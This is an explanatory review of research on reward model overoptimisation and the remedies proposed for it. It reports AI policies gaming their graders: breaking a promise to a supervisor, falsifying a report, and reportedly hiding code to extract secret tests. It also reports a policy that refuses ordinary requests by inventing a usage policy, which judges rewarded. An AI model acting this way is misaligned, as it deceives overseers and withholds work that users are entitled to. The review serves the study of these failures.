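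Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether a finished reward model could be used to train a new agent. They first trained agents on nine games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them labelled automatically from the hidden game score. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train another agent from scratch.

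New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished model should make learning easier because it doesn't change during training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

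During the original training, the judge could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common, and the next version of the reward model would stop rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes dropped temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

Later results with language models, such as those with RFPO's frozen critic, are milder but point the same way.

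### Fresh agents trained on an old reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is about this test, which Ibarz and colleagues covered in half a page. McKinney and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge a learned reward by how well the agent trained alongside it performs. That agent's success doesn't show that the reward captures the task, because the reward may work only for an agent with the same training history.

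Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on forward speed and effort. The original agent and the reward model learned together over 50 rounds, much as in Christiano and colleagues' loop. A program labelled the clips using the true reward. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, and only the agent's amount of practice varied, from 1 million steps in total (20,000 per round) to 8 million (160,000 per round).

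They then froze the reward model and trained fresh agents on it with the same algorithm. For each amount of practice, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five fresh agents on each resulting reward model.

More practice made the original agent better and the fresh agents worse. A researcher who judged the reward models only by the original agent's performance would have picked the ones least useful for training another agent.

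McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the clips being compared, in this case by a program instead of people. An agent trained for 8 million steps runs well for most of its training, so most of its clips show good running. The clips from an agent trained for 1 million steps are spread more evenly from bad to good. A new agent starts by moving at random, and a reward model trained almost entirely on good running has had few examples from which to learn which clumsy movements are progress towards running.

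The comparisons covered the original agent's final behaviour but not its behaviour earlier in training. The agent didn't need the final reward model for those earlier stages, because previous versions of the model had already guided it through them. This explanation fits the data, but McKinney and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and did not test it directly, for example by adding clips of bad running to the 8-million-step data.

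A second experiment shows a different result of poor coverage. An agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inner half. The original agent mostly stays inside, so few of the comparisons cover the outer half, and the reward model's scores there are largely arbitrary. If one outer square happens to score higher than every inner square, a new agent that optimises the learned reward perfectly will go there and stay.

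With a single reward network, some fresh agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. Averaging five networks prevented these failures without noticeably changing the original agent's performance.

On a simpler grid of 10 by 10 squares, fresh agents did no worse when the original agent had practised longer, although the difference between the learned and true rewards, measured directly, did grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the original agent either finds the best policy or fails completely, so a gradual decline cannot occur.

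These results weaken one of the main arguments for learning a reward first, which is that a developer can reuse it. McKinney and colleagues say that a method whose reward works only for the original agent is a way of learning a policy, with the reward as a training aid. Such a method may be enough for a developer who needs one policy in one environment. Reuse does sometimes work, as when Fu and colleagues moved the wall of the maze and their learned reward still trained new policies. But a developer can tell whether a particular reward is reusable only by training a new policy with it.

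### Rewards based on the wrong features

A reward model can also give correct scores by relying on a pattern that no longer holds when circumstances change. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for such cases by measuring which parts of an image affected the predicted reward and then editing the images. They trained their reward models directly on the true reward of an expert's steps, which is easier than learning from comparisons.

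In one task studied by Michaud and colleagues, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal square in one of two corners. The agent covered the goal when it arrived, so the goal disappeared from the image. The reward model had learned to give 1 when no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. When the researchers erased the goal from an image, the model gave a score close to 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. When they added a second goal, the model gave about 0 to an agent that had just reached the first.

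This reward still trained good policies in a version of the task with two goals. Reaching a goal scored about 0 and everything else scored slightly less, so reaching a goal was the best choice. Michaud and colleagues note that the reward would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest. The reward model relied mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the reward model relied on the ball instead. The table shows the game scores of policies trained on the true reward and on learned rewards. The learned rewards all come from images with the score visible.

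| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the on-screen score made Seaquest's predicted rewards much noisier, and the policy trained on them lost 24% of its score. But the policy trained on the true reward lost 47%, so the table is no evidence that relying on the on-screen score caused the loss. Breakout's reward model used a sensible feature and did no better relative to the true reward. A developer who finds a spurious feature therefore learns where a reward might fail, but still can't tell whether it will.

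### Model size, inputs and thin data

Learned rewards may fail because they are too complex. This could mean that the network is too large, its input contains too much information, or there is too little data for what it has to learn.

The evidence suggests that larger networks don't make overoptimisation worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models did better with the same data. Larger policies trained by direct methods were also less prone to overoptimisation. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments of 2025, the largest reward model produced the best policy. These networks were all pretrained language models, and a larger one has probably learned more before it is trained on any comparisons. The results therefore don't show that adding parameters to an untrained network would help.

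Rich inputs give a reward model more chances to learn the wrong thing. The score display in Seaquest is one example, and Fu and colleagues' reward transferred badly when it could depend on the action as well as the state. But removing the shortcut isn't enough. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score in their games, and the new agents still exploited the frozen rewards. In the grid with the wall, the reward model was a tiny network that received only the agent's position, yet new agents still went wrong.

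A reward can also take too little into account, so keeping it simple doesn't prevent failure either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a hand-written reward for average traffic speed, which could lead self-driving cars to block the ramps onto a highway.

Thin data is the best-supported cause, if "thin" includes poor coverage as well as too few comparisons. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, whatever the size of the model. McKinney and colleagues used the same number of comparisons in every HalfCheetah run, but the fresh agents' results still changed with the behaviour shown in the clips. In Zhu and colleagues' theoretical example with four actions, more comparisons of the same two actions don't reveal the value of the other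 two.

No experiment has varied all three factors together, so their relative importance is unknown. A large network may need less coverage because it generalises better, and a rich input may need more because new situations can differ from old ones in more ways.

### Policies that aim to please the grader

Recent language models still overoptimise in the way Gao and colleagues described. This happened with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward in 2025 and with RFPO in 2026.

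Those policies may simply have drifted towards whatever scored well. Gao and colleagues raised the more serious possibility that a policy could deliberately manipulate its reward. In 2022 they thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models now reason about the process that scores them, which it calls the *grader*. In 2025, researchers found reasoning models writing in their reasoning that they intended to cheat on programming tasks. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to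 extract information about secret tests.

Some of these graders were tests or answer keys, not learned reward models. A policy that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could do so with either kind.

Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acts, and good behaviour is ambiguous when the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore taught models that the two wanted different things:

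1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second set reverses the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and measured how much their behaviour differed.

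If a model follows the grader, its style should switch when the grader's supposed preference switches. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

The method was applied to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints on average favoured the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the results changed little over training, so the models had not just become more responsive to instructions in general.

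The increase was clear in short Python problems and in a task involving a promise. The evidence was mixed in two other sets of tasks, one on ethical dilemmas and one on ordinary programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, though the models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks.

They also tested a choice with more at stake than code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

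| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, but much less honest when it had learned the opposite. The gap between these two conditions also widened over training in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

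Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to exploit its rewards. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's choice of code style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's choice by 86 points. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

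When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. The o3 results are also limited because they come from one training run and from checkpoints that differ from the model OpenAI released.

If the trend is general, better coverage would not be enough to correct it. New comparisons can train a reward model to score a particular kind of answer lower, so that the policy loses reward for giving it. But a policy that correctly predicts its grader will also give the right answer in the new cases and earn full reward, so training puts no pressure on it to change how it chooses.

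## Methods for making learned rewards safer to optimise

The most common remedy for overoptimisation limits how much the policy can change and leaves the reward model as it is. Other remedies modify the reward model or collect new judgements to train it on.

### Limits on the policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to apply the KL penalty. The reward model's score arrives at the end of an answer, but every token carries its own charge of about

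β · (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference policy)

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.07 points of reward for a token that training has made twice as probable. Early stopping is a cruder method, in which the developer ends training before the true reward is likely to fall. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

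Such limits can make a large difference. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts. A judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 40.2% of the time when it was trained with a KL penalty and 7.2% of the time when it was trained without one. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the predicted reward but improved the win rate. Capping the reward also improved the win rate.

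But the penalty depends only on how probable an answer was under the reference policy, not on whether the reward model is right about it. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the reference policy gave the overrated answer C 1% of the time. A policy that always gives C incurs a penalty of β × log 100, or about 4.6β. The penalty would be the same if C were the best answer and the reward model had scored it correctly. A strong penalty therefore blocks rare answers whether they are good or bad. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason. It adds that developers have trained reasoning models at scale without a KL penalty, in one case with PPO and rule-based rewards.

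A developer can loosen the limit in stages by periodically making the current policy the new reference policy. If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(r/β), so i stages at strength β lead to the same policy as one stage at β/i. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lowering β on this schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference policy worked better still. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous stage. Resets don't change the reward model's scores, though. In the three-answer example, eight stages that each reach their optimum at the safe strength of β = 4 would end at the policy for β = 0.5, which gives answer C 89.5% of the time.

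### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same task, whose scores the developer combines. It helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose every model's score is off by a shared amount b plus an independent error with variance σ². The average squared error of the mean of K models is then

b² + σ²/K

With b = 1 and σ = 2, the error is 5 for one model and 1.8 for five, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.

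In the grid with the wall, McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The networks' errors in the poorly covered outer half were mostly independent, and averaging lowered the highest spurious scores. If ten squares have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest error averages 1.54 for one network and 0.69 for the mean of five independent networks. Every fresh agent trained on the ensemble did at least as well as the original agent. McKinney and colleagues caution that a remedy that works in such small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

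Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on language models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

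Comparisons show only differences in score, so one reward model might give two answers 3 and 4 while another gives them 103 and 104. Taking the minimum for each answer would then always use the first model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. They tried combining the models' scores using the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, and found only small differences between these methods.

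With best-of-n sampling and reward models of three billion parameters, these were the win rates against summaries from the supervised model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

A larger reward model judged the answers. It had learned from the same comparisons as the smaller models, so it may have shared some of their errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, also preferred the ensembles' answers, but it detected more reward hacking after PPO training.

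Some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the most varied ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after PPO training. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. All five reward models gave these changes higher scores, so the ensemble showed no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

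*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

An ensemble of large reward models takes up a lot of memory, because all of them must score the policy's answers during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Its last layer turns an answer into a list of numbers, e, and multiplies them by a set of weights to get the score. They assume that the numbers describe the answer well and that the uncertainty lies in the weights, which come only from the comparisons. The uncertainty of a score is then proportional to

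√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M adds up e eᵀ over all the answers in the comparisons, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Suppose e has two numbers and M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the training answers rarely varied in the second number. An answer with e = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with e = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.5.

Their training method, AdvPO, uses the estimate in four steps:

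1. Compute M from the comparisons and invert it once.
2. Average the last-layer numbers of the policy's current answers, and do the same for a set of acceptable reference answers.
3. Within the plausible range of weights, find those that make the policy look worst relative to the reference answers. A formula gives them directly.
4. Update the policy using scores from these weights, with the usual KL penalty.

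Ensemble methods often subtract an uncertainty penalty from each answer's reward separately, which can be too cautious. If increasing one of the reward model's weights raises the reward for answer A and lowers it for answer B, no single set of weights can be the worst case for both. AdvPO looks for one worst case for the whole policy, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic.

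They tested AdvPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, with GPT-4 and people judging the answers. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| AdvPO against | Dialogue, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| PPO with three 7-billion-parameter reward models | 29.3–21.9 | 60–33 |
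| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

Good reference answers seem to account for much of the gain on summaries. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full version about as badly as PPO did. But the second row suggests that the uncertainty estimate also helps, because both methods in that row had the reference answers.

AdvPO can miss errors in the representation. If the last layer represents a bad answer the same way as good answers in the data, the estimated uncertainty will be low. Zhang and colleagues did not test models near 70 billion parameters.

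### A pessimistic reward model

Xu and colleagues build the caution into the reward model, so that the policy can train on it without a KL penalty. After ordinary reward training, their method, PET, repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, a supervised model writes 64 answers, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest.
2. A reference policy writes an answer to the same prompt.
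3. An update lowers the score of the picked answer relative to the reference answer, while also keeping the reward model's predictions of the human comparisons accurate.

If the comparisons support a high score, lowering it makes the reward model predict them less accurately, so the score should stay high. A high score with no support in the data can fall without this loss of accuracy. This is a practical version of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed for linear rewards.

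The policies trained with PPO had these win rates against human-written summaries. The KL distance from the reference policy is in brackets:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Pessimism prevented the collapse, and a policy very far from the reference policy still wrote good summaries. But 40.8% is hardly better than the 40.2% an ordinary reward model achieved with a KL penalty. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

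Xu and colleagues prove that PET's result is nearly as good as any best-of-n policy that the data cover. Their PPO policy falls well outside that guarantee. Picking the best of 64 answers moves a policy a KL distance of at most about 3.2, but PPO moved it 114. PET's search for overrated answers therefore did not cover the kind that PPO might find, and the good result at that distance comes from an experiment with one small model.

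### Distilling a reward model into a policy

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, combine a separate reward model with direct training. When each pair has a single label, a larger β only slows DPO's widening of the gap between chosen and rejected answers, without changing where it ends. Fisch and colleagues give the gap a target instead:

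1. Train a reward model on the comparisons.
2. Use it to score pairs of answers, once, before policy training begins. The pairs need no human labels.
3. Train the policy to minimise the squared difference between the reward model's gap and the gap in the policy's implicit rewards.

In the example about the president of South Africa, suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer. Partway through training, the implicit rewards of the two answers differed by 0.46, so the loss at that point is (1 − 0.46)² = 0.29. The loss falls to zero when the gap reaches 1 and rises again if the gap exceeds 1.

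Training takes little more compute than DPO, because the policy doesn't have to generate new answers. If the pairs cover every possible answer, the trained policy is the best one for that reward model under a KL penalty, so it inherits the reward model's errors. The pessimistic version guards against these errors by using several reward models. For each batch, it trains the policy towards whichever reward model the policy already matches best, and adds a KL penalty that makes the policy less likely to drop answers the reference policy gives.

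Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summarisation, using preference data with a deliberate length bias. A reward model treated as the ground truth labelled the comparisons, and they selected 30,000, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When the shorter summary won at least half of the comparisons, every version of distillation beat DPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, the version with a single reward model did best.

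The five reward models were trained on subsets with different length biases, so at least one was likely to offset the bias in the data. The developer must therefore know which bias to vary. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. On dialogue data without an added bias, the five-model version beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%, while the single-model version beat DPO as often as it lost.

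### New judgements on the policy's own answers

None of these methods can show what people think of an answer that nobody has judged, so the direct remedy is to ask people to judge it. In the three-answer example, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy would include answer C. Once the policy gives C 24.7% of the time, about 430 of 1,000 pairs from it would include C, and a reward model trained on those pairs could learn that C is bad. Christiano and colleagues' loop already collected judgements this way, and Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only after they froze the reward.

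In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how well renewing the reward model works for a small language model (410 million parameters). In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them, serving as the ground truth. They trained a new, much smaller reward model on these labels, then used PPO to train the policy on the new reward.

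Overoptimisation decreased with each round, but some remained after the fourth in every set-up. In most set-ups, the gains were small after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample, but reward training then needs more compute each round.

When each round continued training the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. Restarting each round from the supervised model was more reliable, but it discarded what the policy had learned and limited how far it could improve.

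### Repairing a flawed reward

For some tasks, a designer can write down a reward that is nearly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep such a reward and learn only a correction:

repaired reward = designer's reward + g(state, action, next state)

Preference-based reward repair (PBRR) first trains a policy on the current reward. It then collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, which need not perform well. It fits g to all the comparisons collected so far and repeats the process.

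Suppose the designer rewards average traffic speed, the trained cars block a highway ramp, and the judge prefers the reference policy's driving. A correction could match this preference by raising the reward for the reference driving or by lowering it for blocking the ramp. PBRR favours lowering it, because designers more often overrate bad behaviour than underrate good behaviour. It also keeps the correction g near zero for pairs that the designer's reward already ranked correctly. PBRR weakens both biases over time in case they are wrong.

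With the same number of comparisons, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gardening game. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, and each result is an average of three runs.

Because McKinney and colleagues had found that learned rewards often fail when used to train new agents, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, the new policies came close to the best possible result. When they were trained for longer than PBRR had trained during the repair, performance held steady in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The repair had corrected the bad behaviour that a policy could find in a certain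 number of steps, and policies trained for longer apparently found more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise a form of early stopping, in which a new policy is trained for the same number of steps as during the repair.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

A *reasoning* reward model, or judge, writes out an analysis before it scores an answer, so it can use more computation on difficult answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work in which a reasoning judge had an advantage over a rule-based checker on general reasoning tasks. They tested such judges on general instructions, where no rule can check the answer.

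The open model gpt-oss-120b acted as the true judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models were trained to predict its scores, either directly or after reasoning. The reasoning judges were trained first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Both kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed test set.

Policies trained with judges that did not reason showed the usual overoptimisation, while those trained with reasoning judges also scored highly when gpt-oss-120b judged them. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored better than one trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason.

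But when the researchers read the answers of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. Both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judges' instructions already contained a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

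Extra computation alone does not explain the reasoning judges' high scores. Reasoning judges that had not imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did worse, and giving the other judges detailed scoring criteria from gpt-oss-120b did not raise them to the reasoning judges' level. Longer reasoning led to higher-scoring policies. Imitating the large judge's reasoning may also have taught the small judges its weaknesses.

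Reasoning judges require a lot of computing power. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. They left out the KL penalty because it had not improved their results.

### Costs and remaining failures

| Remedy | Main extra cost | Largest test described above | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Running the reference policy | Standard in RLHF | Reward errors remain, and good rare answers are harder to reach |
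| Ensemble | Training and running several reward models | Three reward models of 7 billion parameters | Errors that all members share |
| AdvPO | One matrix and a set of reference answers | Policy of 7 billion | Bad answers that resemble good ones in the last layer |
| PET | An extra training stage with 64 answers per prompt | Policy of 1 billion | Overrated answers that sampling did not find |
| Distillation | Scoring each pair once per reward model | A small version of PaLM 2 | Biases that the reward models do not offset |
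| New judgements | Fresh labels in every round | Policy of 410 million | Mistakes that the judges repeat |
| PBRR | Comparisons and repeated policy training | Four simulated tasks | Behaviour found only by longer training |
| Reasoning judge | About as many processors as the policy | Policy of 8 billion | Answers that argue the judge into a high score |

Apart from the KL penalty, there is little evidence that these remedies work at the scale of the most capable models. The remedies can be combined, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles and a KL penalty complement each other.

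New judgements add information about what people want, which methods that only handle the existing comparisons more cautiously do not. Their cost is also the hardest to reduce. A developer who replaces people with a model saves money but risks the outcome that Liu, Yu and colleagues saw. Most of the language-model tests above measured success with another model's scores, and the policy that invented reasons to refuse did well by that measure.
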